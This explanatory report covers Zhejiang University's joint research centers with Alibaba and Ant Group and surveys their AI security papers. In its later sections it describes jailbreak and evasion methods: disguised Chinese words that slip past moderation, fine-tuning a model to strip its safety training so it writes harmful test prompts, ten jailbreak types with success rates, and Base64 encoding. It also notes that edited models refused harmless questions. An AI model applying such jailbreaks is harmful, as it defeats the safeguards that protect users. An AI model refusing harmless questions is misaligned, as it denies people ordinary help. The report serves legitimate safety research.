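# Zhejiang University's joint research centers with Alibaba and Ant Group

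## How the joint centers are organised

Zhejiang University is a public research university in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where the technology companies Alibaba and Ant Group are also based. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a cloud computing business, and develops the Qwen family of AI models. Ant Group runs the payment service Alipay. TechNode's *Ant Group partners with Zhejiang University to promote intelligent vision technology* (2023) describes Ant as Alibaba's financial affiliate. The two companies have close ties, but each signs its own agreements with the university.

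Since 2017 the university has founded several joint centers with Alibaba or Ant Group. A joint center is a research body that the university and a company set up by agreement, usually with a director from each side. Some have little to do with security, such as one that works on cancer and other chronic diseases and another that works on 3D vision. Others work on data privacy or on AI security, which means protecting AI models, their data and the systems that run them against attack and misuse.

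### The centers with Alibaba

On 31 May 2017, Yan Jianhua, a vice president of the university, and Zhang Jianfeng, Alibaba's chief technology officer, signed a strategic cooperation agreement. Zhejiang University's *ZJU and Alibaba Join Forces to Promote Research & Development* (2017) lists the agreement's fields as cutting-edge technology, healthcare, big data, and the humanities and social sciences. China Daily's *Zhejiang University, Alibaba sign cooperation agreement* is more specific about the technology, naming artificial intelligence and information security. It also describes plans for a research center that would recruit scientists worldwide to work for both the university and Alibaba. Alibaba's experts would advise students on their studies and careers.

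That center is AZFT, the Alibaba–Zhejiang University joint research center on frontier technologies. It has no settled English name and also appears as "Cutting-edge Technology Research Center", "Frontier Technology Joint Research Center" and "Joint Research Institute of Frontier Technologies". Zhejiang Lab, also called Zhijiang Laboratory, is a separate body. Dou (2017) reported in *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab* that the provincial government, the university and Alibaba opened it together in September 2017.

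AZFT is made up of laboratories, each with its own subjects and staff. The web data mining laboratory dates from July 2017. Its page on AZFT's website, *互联网数据挖掘实验室*, lists as partners Zhejiang University, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and several parts of Alibaba, including its research arm, DAMO Academy, and its search division. Zhao Li of Alibaba is the director, and Cai Deng, a professor of computer science, and Yao Chengwei are the members from Zhejiang University. The laboratory's stated aims are to do research of international standing in search, personalised recommendation, language processing and computer vision, and to apply the results in Alibaba's business to make the company more competitive.

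Security work also began in 2017, when the university and Alibaba set up an Internet of Things Security Lab. On 24 May 2018 they opened a broader one, the AZFT Cyberspace Security Laboratory, which AZFT's associate director Bu Jiajun presented as an upgrade. Its leaders were Kui Ren, then director of the university's cyberspace security research center, and Du Yuejin, Alibaba's chief security expert. According to Zhejiang University's *Alibaba joins ZJU in establishing cyberspace security laboratory* (2018), the laboratory had a five-year plan covering system security, Internet of Things security, cloud security, data protection and AI security. The plan would have ended in 2023. The laboratory's researchers came from three of the university's colleges and from company groups such as Alibaba's Turing Lab.

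AZFT also had a knowledge engine laboratory, which worked on knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things, such as a product and its maker) and ways to reason over them. The laboratory had a research intern from August 2018 until 2022.

The university and Alibaba have founded other bodies that the public notices do not place under AZFT. The university's Information Technology Center and Alibaba Cloud opened a laboratory for cloud computing, AI and networks on 3 April 2018, according to Zhejiang University's *ZJU joins hands with Alibaba Cloud to establish “SmartCloud Laboratory”* (2018). A joint institute for digital health followed on 3 March 2021. Its directors were university vice president Zhou Tianhua and Alibaba vice president Hua Xiansheng, and its main subject was the prevention and treatment of cancer and other major chronic diseases (Zhejiang University,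 2021).

Zhejiang University and Alibaba signed their most recent agreement on 14 July 2025, to build a joint laboratory for AI security. 西安交通大学's *它山之石资料汇编* (2025), a news digest from Xi'an Jiaotong University, lists the laboratory's main topics as safety mechanisms for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), protection across many languages, and safety testing of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Researchers had already presented their plans for the first ten projects. The digest does not name any directors or specify whether the new laboratory replaces the one from 2018 or operates alongside it.

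### The centers with Ant Group

Ant signed its first broad agreement with the university, a strategic partnership, on 4 July 2019, two years after Alibaba's. The signatories were He Lianzhen, a vice president of the university, and Hu Xiaoming, president of Ant Financial, as Ant Group was then called. Zhejiang University's *ZJU and Ant Financial enter into partnership* (2019) lists a financial technology research center, a collection of case studies, a framework of industry standards, joint doctoral and postdoctoral programs, an internship base and help with a "smart campus". On the same occasion, the university's Information Technology Center and Alipay agreed to establish a Smart Cloud Laboratory. Alibaba Cloud had opened a laboratory with nearly the same name with the same department a year earlier, and it is unclear whether the two are the same laboratory.

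The research center became the Zhejiang University–Ant Group Fintech Center (ZAFC). It has three laboratories: the Global Fintech Lab, the Data Security and Privacy Protection Lab and the Intelligent Computing Lab. The data security lab was the first, with Kui Ren and Ant Group vice president Tao Wei as co-directors.

Sources disagree about when ZAFC began. Zhejiang University (2020), announcing a white paper on AI security from the data security laboratory, gives 2019. ZIBS's *Zhejiang University-Ant Group Fintech Center* (2024), a page from the university's international business school, gives September 2020. Neither explains the difference, but the earlier date is most likely that of the agreement and the later one that of the formal opening. The center was still a plan in July 2019, since Zhejiang University (2019) wrote in a second notice of the signing that the two parties "will establish"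 it. Yet the data security laboratory seems to have been at work before September 2020, because the white paper came out that December after almost a year of research and writing.

Two later bodies with Ant are separate from ZAFC, at least in name. On 29 March 2023 the university and Ant agreed to set up one of them, the Intelligent Vision Joint Laboratory, to work on machine vision, 3D reconstruction and image generation. According to the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang University, Ant Group join hands on intelligent vision technology*, the laboratory was to start with 3D models of scenes and animated digital humans, move on to complex objects in moving surroundings, and eventually reproduce large real-world scenes.

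The other is a joint research center for big data cognitive computing, which Ant Group and the university announced on 12 November 2025. Its theme is "AI for Data", the use of AI to store, query and analyse data, especially structured data in databases. *聚焦“AI for Data” 蚂蚁集团与浙江大学共建联合研究中心* (2025), a report from the news site Huanqiu (环球网), describes plans for a shared platform that combines data storage, search and model training, and for projects that join Ant's business applications to the university's research in medicine and education. Ant and the university had already worked together for two years on analysing big data with large models.

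### How a center works

Paired leadership is the most visible feature of these bodies, though the published accounts of the newest ones name nobody.

| Body | Start | Lead from the company | Lead from the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data mining laboratory (AZFT) | July 2017 | Zhao Li | Cai Deng, Yao Chengwei |
| Cyberspace Security Laboratory (AZFT) | 24 May 2018 | Du Yuejin | Kui Ren |
| Data Security and Privacy Protection Lab (ZAFC) | 2019 or 2020 | Tao Wei | Kui Ren |
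| Institute of Future Digital Health | 3 March 2021 | Hua Xiansheng | Zhou Tianhua |
| Intelligent Vision Joint Laboratory | 29 March 2023 | not named | not named |
| AI security joint laboratory | 14 July 2025 | not named | not named |
| Big data cognitive computing center | 12 November 2025 | not named | not named |

Kui Ren led the university's side of both Alibaba's security laboratory and Ant's, and has since become dean of the College of Computer Science and Technology and executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, according to the university's 2025 staff profile of its security researchers, *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*. A student or junior professor in security at the university could easily end up going through the same office to work with either company.

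The company brings problems, and often data, that a university cannot produce. At the 2018 opening, Du Yuejin argued that Alibaba's range of internet services made it the best place for security research and practice. The university brings professors and students. The work comes in batches of projects, like the ten that opened the AI security laboratory, and people move in both directions between the company and the university. For the big data center, 环球网 lists mutual appointments of experts, project internships and joint research topics. The 2019 agreement with Ant had already provided for joint doctoral training and an internship base, so doctoral students could base their theses on company problems from the start.

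The web data mining laboratory is the clearest example of research that serves the business. One of its projects, a platform called Shensuanzi (roughly "master fortune-teller"), predicted which products would sell best and in what quantity. Alibaba used it to plan for Double Eleven, its annual shopping festival on 11 November, in 2019. AZFT credits the platform with helping a program for best-selling consumer goods reach a record 17 products with sales above 100 million (presumably yuan) and 113 "super products". Another 5,000-plus promising products supplied 44 percent of the growth in their sector.

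The partners measured success by these results from a sales campaign. The results include no forecast error and no comparison with what Alibaba's merchants would have sold without the platform, so they cannot show how good the predictions were.

### Money, contracts and signs of life

Neither the university's notices of the 2017, 2018 and 2019 agreements nor the reports on the two centers of 2025 give a budget. Such figures can be disclosed. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2025) announced that Ant Digital Technologies, one of Ant's companies, planned to invest up to HK$100 million over three years in their joint laboratory for AI and Web3. Without a comparable figure for Hangzhou, outsiders cannot tell whether a center there is a large program with its own staff or just a name for a few student projects.

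These accounts also omit the contracts and the rules on publication, which matter more than the money for security research. A laboratory that studies attacks on AI systems may well find weaknesses in its sponsor's products. The public record does not establish whether the company can delay or stop a paper, who owns the patents, or how much of the company's data the university may show to others who want to check a result.

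It is also unclear whether AZFT is still active. The newest content on the web data mining laboratory's page is from 2019. The university's profile of its security researchers, *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, lists two laboratories in an edition from about 2022: the Alibaba cyberspace security laboratory and the data security laboratory, which it places under the fintech center with Ant. An edition from about 2024 still lists both. The 2025 profile no longer names them and mentions only "more than ten" joint platforms with partners that include Alibaba and Ant. The laboratories may have closed, or the text may just have been shortened. The evidence suggests that some AZFT laboratories were active until about 2022 and that the security laboratory still existed on paper until about 2024.

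### Center output and co-authored work

This makes it hard to say what the centers have produced, so this report distinguishes two kinds of work. *Center output* is a publication or system that itself names a joint center or one of its laboratories as its source, affiliation or funder. The 2020 white paper is center output because it carries the data security laboratory's name. *Co-authored work* is a paper that has authors from both the university and the company but does not name a joint center, even if its subject is close to a center's program.

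The distinction matters more because the centers are far from the only link between the university and the companies. Zhejiang University lists several others in the 2025 profile. Qin Zhan, a deputy dean of the cybersecurity school, has led more than ten projects in about five years for Huawei, Alibaba, Ant and other companies, and some of the results have gone into DataTrust, Alibaba's data security platform. Yang Kun has a grant from a research fund that Ant runs with the China Computer Federation. Chu Zhixuan worked on large models at Alibaba and Ant before joining the university. Any of these links can lead to a joint paper without a center being involved.

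Crediting every paper with an Alibaba author and a Zhejiang author to a joint center would inflate the centers' record, perhaps by a lot. Alibaba's own totals are further evidence of this. Between 2022 and July 2025, according to the 西安交通大学 digest, the company worked with more than 80 Chinese universities on nearly 300 projects, which led to almost 500 papers in leading journals and conferences, about a third of them on AI security.

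A center may also have paid for a student's internship or supplied a dataset without being mentioned in the paper. Co-authored work therefore shows that people at the two institutions collaborated, but it is weak evidence of whether or how a center was involved.

### The companies' centers at other universities

Both companies also work on AI security with partners other than Zhejiang University. Ant and Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded an Artificial Intelligence and Security Joint Research Center in December 2024, according to GMT8 Press' *Ant Group attends the establishment ceremony of the School of Computer Science* (2025). Professor Liu Gongshen's entry for the project, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *共建上海交通大学-蚂蚁集团“人工智能与安全”联合研究中心*, gives a start date a year earlier, 1 December 2023, and an end date of 1 December 2026. The project list on the same site, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's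 *Research Projects*, gives the same end date but has a posting date of 17 December 2024, which fits the later founding better. The Shanghai center has a published term, while the Hangzhou announcements give none apart from the five-year plan of 2018.

Alibaba opened its newest joint research center with Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan on 18 November 2026 (程, 郜 and 黄, 2026, *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴共建智能攻防联合研究中心*). The center covers intelligent attack and defence and frontier security, and it started nine projects that day, compared with ten at the start of the Zhejiang laboratory. The subjects overlap heavily, as both centers study attacks on large language models and the security of agents. The Wuhan center also studies software security and the protection of private data when several parties pool it. The 2025 digest lists neither topic for Alibaba's laboratory in Hangzhou, where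 the university's separate laboratory with Ant has handled data privacy.

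## Threats to AI systems and defences against them

The centers' clearest output on AI security is the *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper (2020)*, from ZAFC's data security laboratory. Zhejiang University announced it on 29 December 2020 without naming individual authors. It runs to nearly 60,000 words and is mainly a survey. The laboratory described the known threats, weighed the strengths and weaknesses of recent research for different uses of AI and different kinds of attacker, and proposed a general security solution for AI applications. CESI, a think tank under China's industry ministry, had published its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* a year earlier.

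### Models, data and the systems that carry them

The laboratory grouped threats by whether they target the AI model, its data, or the system that runs it. The announcement gives no examples, so the ones here come from the wider field.

The standard threat to a model is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Ji Xiaoyu's course slides on AI security at Zhejiang University give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a slightly altered stop sign for a green light and drives on. Such errors are possible because the boundaries that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) draws between categories do not match human perception. A change that a person would ignore can push an input across a boundary.

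Attackers can target data before or after training. In data poisoning, an attacker adds bad examples to the training data so that the model learns something false. Zheng Tianhang, one of the university's security researchers, has studied poisoning of models that forecast traffic on wireless networks, according to the university's 2025 staff profile. An operator that relied on a poisoned forecast could send capacity to the wrong place. After training, an attacker may be able to recover private data from the model. For example, someone who can only query a face recognition model may be able to reconstruct a rough portrait of a person in the training set. Cryptography can hide data during a computation, but it does not by itself stop a model's answers from revealing what the model learned.

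The carrying system includes the machine learning software, the libraries it depends on and the hardware. If an image library mishandles a malformed picture, the whole program can crash, however good the model is.

Later classifications are more detailed. *AI システムを守る*, a guide by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu from Japan's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes eleven known types of attack and links them to effects such as leaked information, a compromised system or wasted computing power. This classification is probably more useful to a company deciding what to protect first.

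The university also wrote that "provably safe artificial intelligence" would give China's national AI strategy a solid security foundation. The announcement does not define the phrase or describe the proposed solution. Researchers usually call a defence provable if it comes with a mathematical guarantee, for example that no change below a certain size to a picture can alter the model's answer. Other defences, including the two joint ones described below, have only been shown to work against the attacks they were tested on. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, described defence systems for AI in general as still exploratory.

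### Disguised words in Chinese text

TextShield, a defence against adversarial examples in Chinese, appeared in August 2020, a few months before the white paper. Websites use classifiers to find abuse and pornography in users' posts, and users evade them by disguising words, such as by writing "idi0t" in English. Chinese gives them many more ways to do this, since it has more than 50,000 characters, many of which look or sound alike. Correcting the spelling is also difficult, because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

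*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses a translation model to turn disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese before it reaches the classifier. For example, given 堵搏, which means nothing, the model should return 赌博, "gambling". The team trained it on two million pairs of disguised and original sentences for each task, half made from film reviews and half from the posts collected for the study.

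It misses some disguises, so the classifier behind it gets three descriptions of each character. The first captures meaning, learned from the characters that usually appear nearby. The second captures shape, which a small image-recognition network extracts from a picture of the character. The third captures sound, taken from the character's spelling in pinyin, the standard romanisation. 堵 ("block") and 赌 ("gamble") differ in meaning but look similar and sound the same, so a classifier with all three descriptions can still recognise one disguised as the other. The team trained the classifier on the combined descriptions.

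TextShield is partly the center's work. Shouling Ji, the corresponding author, lists AZFT as one of his affiliations, and the acknowledgements list AZFT as a funder alongside Ant Financial and several government programs.

The team first tested TextShield on 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic posts that real users had disguised. An unprotected classifier called TextCNN caught fewer than half. With the full defence, it caught more than 90 percent, even among posts with more than three disguised words. The defence barely changed accuracy on ordinary posts, which stayed at 88 percent for abuse and fell from 90 to 89 percent for pornography.

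In a harder test, an automatic attack could query the whole defended system, see its confidence scores and change up to four words. Li and colleagues ran the same attack on four commercial moderation services.

| System | Attack success, abuse | Attack success, pornography |
|---|---|---|
| TextCNN, unprotected | 86.0% | 83.9% |
| Alibaba GreenNet | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 93.8% | 89.7% |
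| Huawei Moderation | 88.8% | 81.4% |
| Netease Yidun | 90.3% | 81.8% |
| TextCNN with TextShield | 21.9% | 23.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary posts was a poor predictor of security. Netease Yidun was the most accurate of the four services at detecting abuse, but nine in ten attacks on it succeeded.

The comparison with the services makes TextShield look somewhat better than it is, because the team trained its classifiers on posts from the same collections as the test posts and its translation model on the same six kinds of disguise that the attack used. The posts from real users are better evidence, but more than 98 percent of the real disguises that the team examined fell into those six kinds, so the tests show little about how TextShield would perform if users invented a new kind.

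The translation model also missed some familiar disguises. It corrected fewer than 20 percent of sound-alike substitutions in abusive posts and fewer than 30 percent in pornographic ones, leaving the rest to the classifier. Pinyin with further misspellings was even harder to correct. Li and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker who knows how it works.

In 2020 the team was adding TextShield to Alibaba GreenNet, which had done no better than the unprotected classifier. Other research has also been put to practical use, according to the university's staff profile, which lists the AI security testing platform of City Brain, Hangzhou's city management system, among the products that use results from Qin Zhan's projects. The profile gives no measure of how well the platform works.

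TextShield protected small neural networks of a kind that large language models have since overtaken, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. A 2023 defence by other researchers, also called *TextShield*, instead detects adversarial sentences from saliency, a measure of how strongly each word influences the classifier's output.

### Released models and forbidden uses

A company that publishes a model also loses control over how others modify it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can adapt an image classifier to guess people's sexual orientation, or an image generator to make fake faces. This threat does not fit well into the white paper's classes, since the attacker retrains a copy of the model without touching the owner's systems.

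In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make such retraining so slow that starting from scratch would be easier. They named the method after a device that aliens use to sabotage science on Earth in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Researchers from Zhejiang University and Ant Group wrote the paper, and Ant helped fund the work, but the paper names no joint center.

The method alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the defender plays the attacker, fine-tuning copies of the model on examples of the forbidden task and recording how well they do. The defender then changes the original model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that future copies would do worse. In the other, the defender trains the model on its proper task so that it stays useful. For a model with weights θ, the aim is to minimise

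μ · L_proper(θ) − L_forbidden(φ(θ)),

where L is the model's error on a task, φ stands for fine-tuning and μ sets how much the proper task counts.

Training a model to fail often breaks down with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, because the updates grow as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues replaced it with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which makes the updates shrink as p approaches zero. They also designed an alternative that makes the model spread its guesses evenly over all possible answers. The first version can block one use of a set of pictures, such as sorting faces by race, and leave others intact. The second blocks every classification task on those pictures but does not need labelled examples.

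In the main test, the proper task was to recognise ten simple classes of photographs, and the forbidden task was to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the training data, an unprotected model reached 84.8 percent accuracy on the forbidden task, and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7 percent. The SOPHON model reached 15.2 percent, where guessing would give 10. Its accuracy on the proper task fell from 99.6 to 96.2 percent. An earlier method, non-transferable learning, gave almost no protection once fine-tuning began, and the model it was applied to reached 84.4 percent on the forbidden task.

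The team also protected an image generator against being adapted to faces. After 20 passes, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch.

These results depend on the attacker's choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. With Adam and Adadelta, two common optimisers that adjust their own step size, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes. Deng and colleagues continued training for another 30 passes, and accuracy reached 75.6 and 78.8 percent, a partial success for the attacker by the paper's definition. This was better than training from scratch but took about ten times as many passes, and accuracy remained well short of what fine-tuning an unprotected model achieves.

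The simulated attackers had also used Adam, but for only 50 steps at a time. Fifty passes in the main setup come to 12,500 steps, so the defender may not have simulated long enough attacks.

SOPHON therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it. The delay matters little for a small classifier, because a patient attacker can wait or train a new model. It could matter a lot for a model that costs millions to train, but the experiments used far smaller models. The defender also has to foresee the forbidden use and collect examples of it. Deng and colleagues left language models to future work and made only preliminary tests against LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method now widely used on language models.

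### ChatGPT and flaws in ordinary software

Flaws in the software around a model are mostly ordinary bugs. Maintainers have to read the reports, pick out those that affect security, rank them, write repairs and check that the repairs work. *Exploring ChatGPT's Capabilities on Vulnerability Management* (Liu, Liu et al., 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could help with these tasks. It studies AI as a security tool rather than attacks on AI. Researchers from Zhejiang University, Ant Group and several other institutions co-wrote the paper. Haiqin Weng is the only author from Ant, as with SOPHON.

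The team compared ChatGPT with 11 existing tools on six tasks and 70,346 samples. It first tried several prompt styles on a small set of examples, mostly with GPT-3.5, then ran the full test with GPT-4. Both models were the March 2023 versions. The table gives F1 for three of the tasks, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a system misses true cases or raises false alarms.

| Task | GPT-4 | Existing tool |
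|---|---|---|
| Summarising bug reports (word overlap with the reference title) | 39.2 | 31.4 (iTAPE) |
| Finding security-related reports (F1) | 0.57 | 0.71 (DKG) |
| Rating severity | slightly worse on average | DiffCVSS |
| Repairing real flaws | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 (ExtractFix) |
| Judging whether a patch is correct (F1) | 0.73 | 0.68 (Invalidator) |
| Choosing patches for stable software versions (F1) | 0.79 | 0.87 (PatchNet) |

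GPT-4 did best on tasks close to ordinary writing. Twenty developers rated summaries of 100 bug reports and found ChatGPT's more correct than iTAPE's. The five most experienced developers gave ChatGPT's summaries an average of 3.76 out of 5 and iTAPE's 2.74.

More information in the prompt sometimes made the answers worse. When Liu and colleagues supplied both a patch and its description, ChatGPT tended to check whether the two matched rather than whether the patch fixed the bug. Removing the description raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.52 to 0.63 in a preliminary test. Severity rating improved most when the team gave ChatGPT labelled examples, asked it to summarise what they had in common and added that summary to the prompt.

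The repair result is the most striking but the weakest statistically, since it rests on 12 flaws. All of them date from 2012 to 2018, so the official fixes may have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 repaired more flaws than a group of older language models, which had repaired eight, but part of that lead may come from better handling of its answers. The team wrote a new procedure for inserting ChatGPT's code into the original file. In a preliminary test with GPT-3.5, this alone raised the number of programs that compiled from 138 to 259 out of 350.

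Newer models have overtaken both versions of ChatGPT, so the scores reflect what AI could do in early 2023. The problem with inserting code is less tied to that date because it came from the software around the model.

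## Testing and correcting language models

Even a chatbot that no one has tampered with can do harm by giving a good answer to a dangerous question. Developers use safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a way of scoring the answers, to estimate how often this happens. *S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark with 220,000 prompts. Seven of the paper's twelve authors, including Kui Ren, are from Zhejiang University, and five are from Alibaba. The paper doesn't mention a joint center, so it counts as co-authored work. An unnamed industrial partner has used S-Eval to test several models that serve millions of people.

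### How S-Eval writes and marks its tests

The team first merged government policies and companies' content rules into eight broad dimensions of risk: crimes and illegal activities, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics and morality, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, and inappropriate suggestions in finance, law and medicine. They then divided these into 102 specific risks, using up to four levels. For example, crimes include economic crimes, which include tax evasion.

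Ordinary chatbots are bad at writing dangerous questions for safety tests. When the team asked for test prompts about crime, GPT-4 refused 80 percent of the requests and produced a usable prompt for 12.3 percent. Qwen-14B-Chat, one of Alibaba's open models, refused none but produced a usable prompt for 19 percent. The team therefore fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat to break its safety training and teach it to write test prompts, which raised its rate to 82.8 percent. The fine-tuned model can write a prompt from the definition of a risk, from background material collected on the web, or by rewriting an old prompt to make its intent less obvious. It can also disguise each prompt with any of ten jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

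A filter then removed near-duplicates and any prompt that a group of trial models answered safely. This left 10,000 plain prompts in Chinese, 10,000 in English and 200,000 jailbreak versions.

A second fine-tuned copy of Qwen-14B-Chat gives each answer a label (safe or unsafe), a score from 0 to 1 and a short explanation. It was trained on 100,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had labelled and specialists had corrected.

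In an invented example, the risk being tested is bad financial advice, which falls under inappropriate suggestions. From the definition of this risk, the first model might write: "My neighbour is sure about one company's shares. Should I put all my savings into them?" The chatbot under test replies that today is a good day to buy. The judge labels the reply unsafe, scores it near 0 and explains that the reply ignores the risk of losing everything. A reply that explained this risk would score near 1. In the jailbreak version, the prompt might also tell the chatbot to begin with "Sure, here it is". The judge then receives only the original question and the reply, because the jailbreak text could confuse it.

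The safety score of a model is the share of plain prompts that it answers safely:

SS = (1/|P|) · Σ J(p, r)

Here P is the set of prompts, r is the model's answer to prompt p, and J is 1 if the judge labels the answer safe and 0 if not. For jailbreaks, the paper reports the share of unsafe answers instead. A model that refused every request would score 100 percent, because S-Eval has no harmless questions to test for needless refusals.

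The team checked the judge against human labels on 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 English answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe ones.

| Judge | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| S-Eval's judge | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 78.0% | 72.4% |
| LLaMA-Guard-2 | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| Searching for phrases of refusal | 74.1% | 70.2% |

All 2,000 answers came from Qwen-7B-Chat, a smaller model in the same family as the one the judge is based on, so the judge may be less accurate on other models' answers. The ranking of models seems to depend less on the choice of judge. Across 12 models, the English scores from S-Eval's judge and Meta's safety classifier LLaMA-Guard-2 had a correlation of 0.92.

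### Results for 21 models

Yuan and colleagues tested 21 models on a sample of 1,000 plain prompts in each language, with ten jailbreak versions of each prompt. Baidu's ErnieBot-4.0 had the highest safety scores, 79.7 percent in Chinese and 87.6 percent in English. The team suspected that an outside filter for sensitive words raised its scores, in which case they reflect the whole product rather than the model alone. Yi-34B-Chat scored lowest in Chinese, with 46.7 percent, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored lowest in English, with 34.2 percent.

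Alibaba's Qwen-72B-Chat was the best open model in Chinese, at 73.1 percent. Alibaba staff helped design the test, and both the prompt writer and the judge are versions of Qwen, so this result needs an independent check more than the others do.

With one narrow exception, every model scored lower on S-Eval than on each of four older benchmarks. Most scored 95 percent or more on one of these, AdvBench. The lower scores result partly from the filter, which had already removed the prompts that models tend to answer safely, though the paper treats them as a sign that S-Eval is a better test. The wider spread of scores is better evidence of this, because S-Eval separates models that AdvBench rates as nearly equal.

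The team compared ten models of different sizes from three families in English. Scores rose with size but dropped for the largest model in each family. LLaMA-2 scored 85.1 percent with 13 billion weights and 77.2 percent with 70 billion. The team infers that each family has a threshold beyond which growth may stop improving safety. Three families are thin evidence for that, and Qwen's drop, from 73.5 percent at 14 billion weights to 71.5 percent at 72 billion, is small enough to be chance.

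Language made a larger difference for some models. Baichuan2-13B-Chat fell from 77.4 percent in English to 33.9 in Korean, and ChatGLM3-6B from 59.7 in Chinese to 29.2 in French. The paper concludes that models are less safe in languages with less training text. Its figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo only partly fit this conclusion. The two averaged 56.0 percent in English and 46.2 in Swahili, but did better in Bengali (53.0) than in French (51.5). ChatGLM3-6B scored highest in Korean because many of its Korean answers were irrelevant or repetitive, and the judge counted these as safe.

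Decoding settings control how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Raising two of them, temperature and top-p, lowered the scores of the Qwen and LLaMA-2 models. But this experiment used only prompts that the model had answered safely without randomness, so the scores could only fall. It shows that randomness can make some safe answers unsafe, but it did not test the reverse.

Used singly, the ten types of jailbreak drew unsafe answers to an average of 48 percent of prompts in Chinese and 44 percent in English, compared with 40 and 38 percent for the plain questions. An attacker who tried all ten on the same question succeeded at least once in 99 percent of cases in Chinese and 96 percent in English. Encoding the question, for example in Base64, worked on only 2.5 percent of Chinese prompts with the small Qwen-1.8B-Chat but on 20 percent with GPT-4o, presumably because the stronger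 model could decode it.

All of these models are now several generations old, but the benchmark has had some use elsewhere. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists it as one of five benchmarks that researchers refer to in red teaming, which tests a system by simulated attack.

### Editing harmful answers out of a model

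When a model gives harmful answers, developers usually train it further on many examples of good ones. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead tried changing only one part of one layer, using a single example.

This paper came from one of the joint centers. Six of its ten authors list the Zhejiang University–Ant Group Joint Laboratory of Knowledge Graph as an affiliation, and a seventh, Qishen Zhang, works at Ant. The acknowledgements list a research fund backed by Tencent, an Alibaba rival, but no funding from Ant.

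The method, called DINM, starts with a harmful question wrapped in a jailbreak, one safe answer and one unsafe answer. A language model is a stack of layers, and each passes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, to the next. DINM runs both answers through the model and picks the layer where their hidden states are furthest apart:

ℓ* = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Each layer contains a small two-step network, and DINM changes only the weights of the second step in the chosen layer, which largely determine what that layer passes on. Everything else in the model stays fixed. Over a few training steps, DINM minimises

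c · L_edit + L_keep,

where L_edit is −log of the probability of the safe answer, L_keep measures how far the model's response to an ordinary request has drifted from the original, and c sets the balance between them. DINM also attaches a short instruction to the end of every user's query, telling the model to give the right response to reasonable requests.

To test the method, the team built SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, and the team combined these 540 questions with 48 jailbreak prompts. SafeEdit's test set has 1,350 cases. After each edit, the team tested the model on the query used for the edit and on four variations: the question alone, the question with a different jailbreak prompt, a different question with the same prompt, and a different question with a different prompt. A classifier with about 97 percent accuracy marked the answers.

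| Measure | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, before → after | Mistral-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the edited query | 44.4% → 96.0% | 41.3% → 95.4% |
| Safe answers, new question and new jailbreak | 21.2% → 77.5% | 48.7% → 93.6% |
| Safe answers, average of the four variations | 43.5% → 86.7% | 47.3% → 96.8% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 55.2% → 53.4% | 51.2% → 47.5% |
| Summaries (word overlap with a reference) | 22.3 → 20.2 | 16.4 → 13.0 |

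When the team edited a random layer instead, the average share of safe answers across all five tests fell from 96.6 to 67.9 percent for Mistral and from 88.6 to 80.3 percent for LLaMA2.

The attached instruction alone, without any editing, raised the same average from about 44 to 65 percent for LLaMA2 and from about 46 to 72 percent for Mistral. Editing without the instruction raised it to 82 and 80 percent, respectively. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by adding a sentence to the prompt, which takes almost no effort and is easy to undo.

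The edited models also became worse at ordinary tasks. Some refused harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, and DINM tended to produce repetitive text. In a separate comparison, a conventional training method did more damage. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made Mistral almost as safe as DINM did (93.7 percent against 97.1), but it cut the share of factual questions that Mistral answered correctly from 51.2 to 6.1 percent. DINM reduced it to 42.9 percent.

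Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM erases harmful tendencies and that conventional training only bypasses them. They trained a probe to measure toxicity in the weights of the chosen layer, and found that DINM reduced it by 2.72 percent while conventional training barely changed it. That reduction is small for such a large change in behaviour, and the paper presents the mechanism as a hypothesis.

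### How well the edits hold

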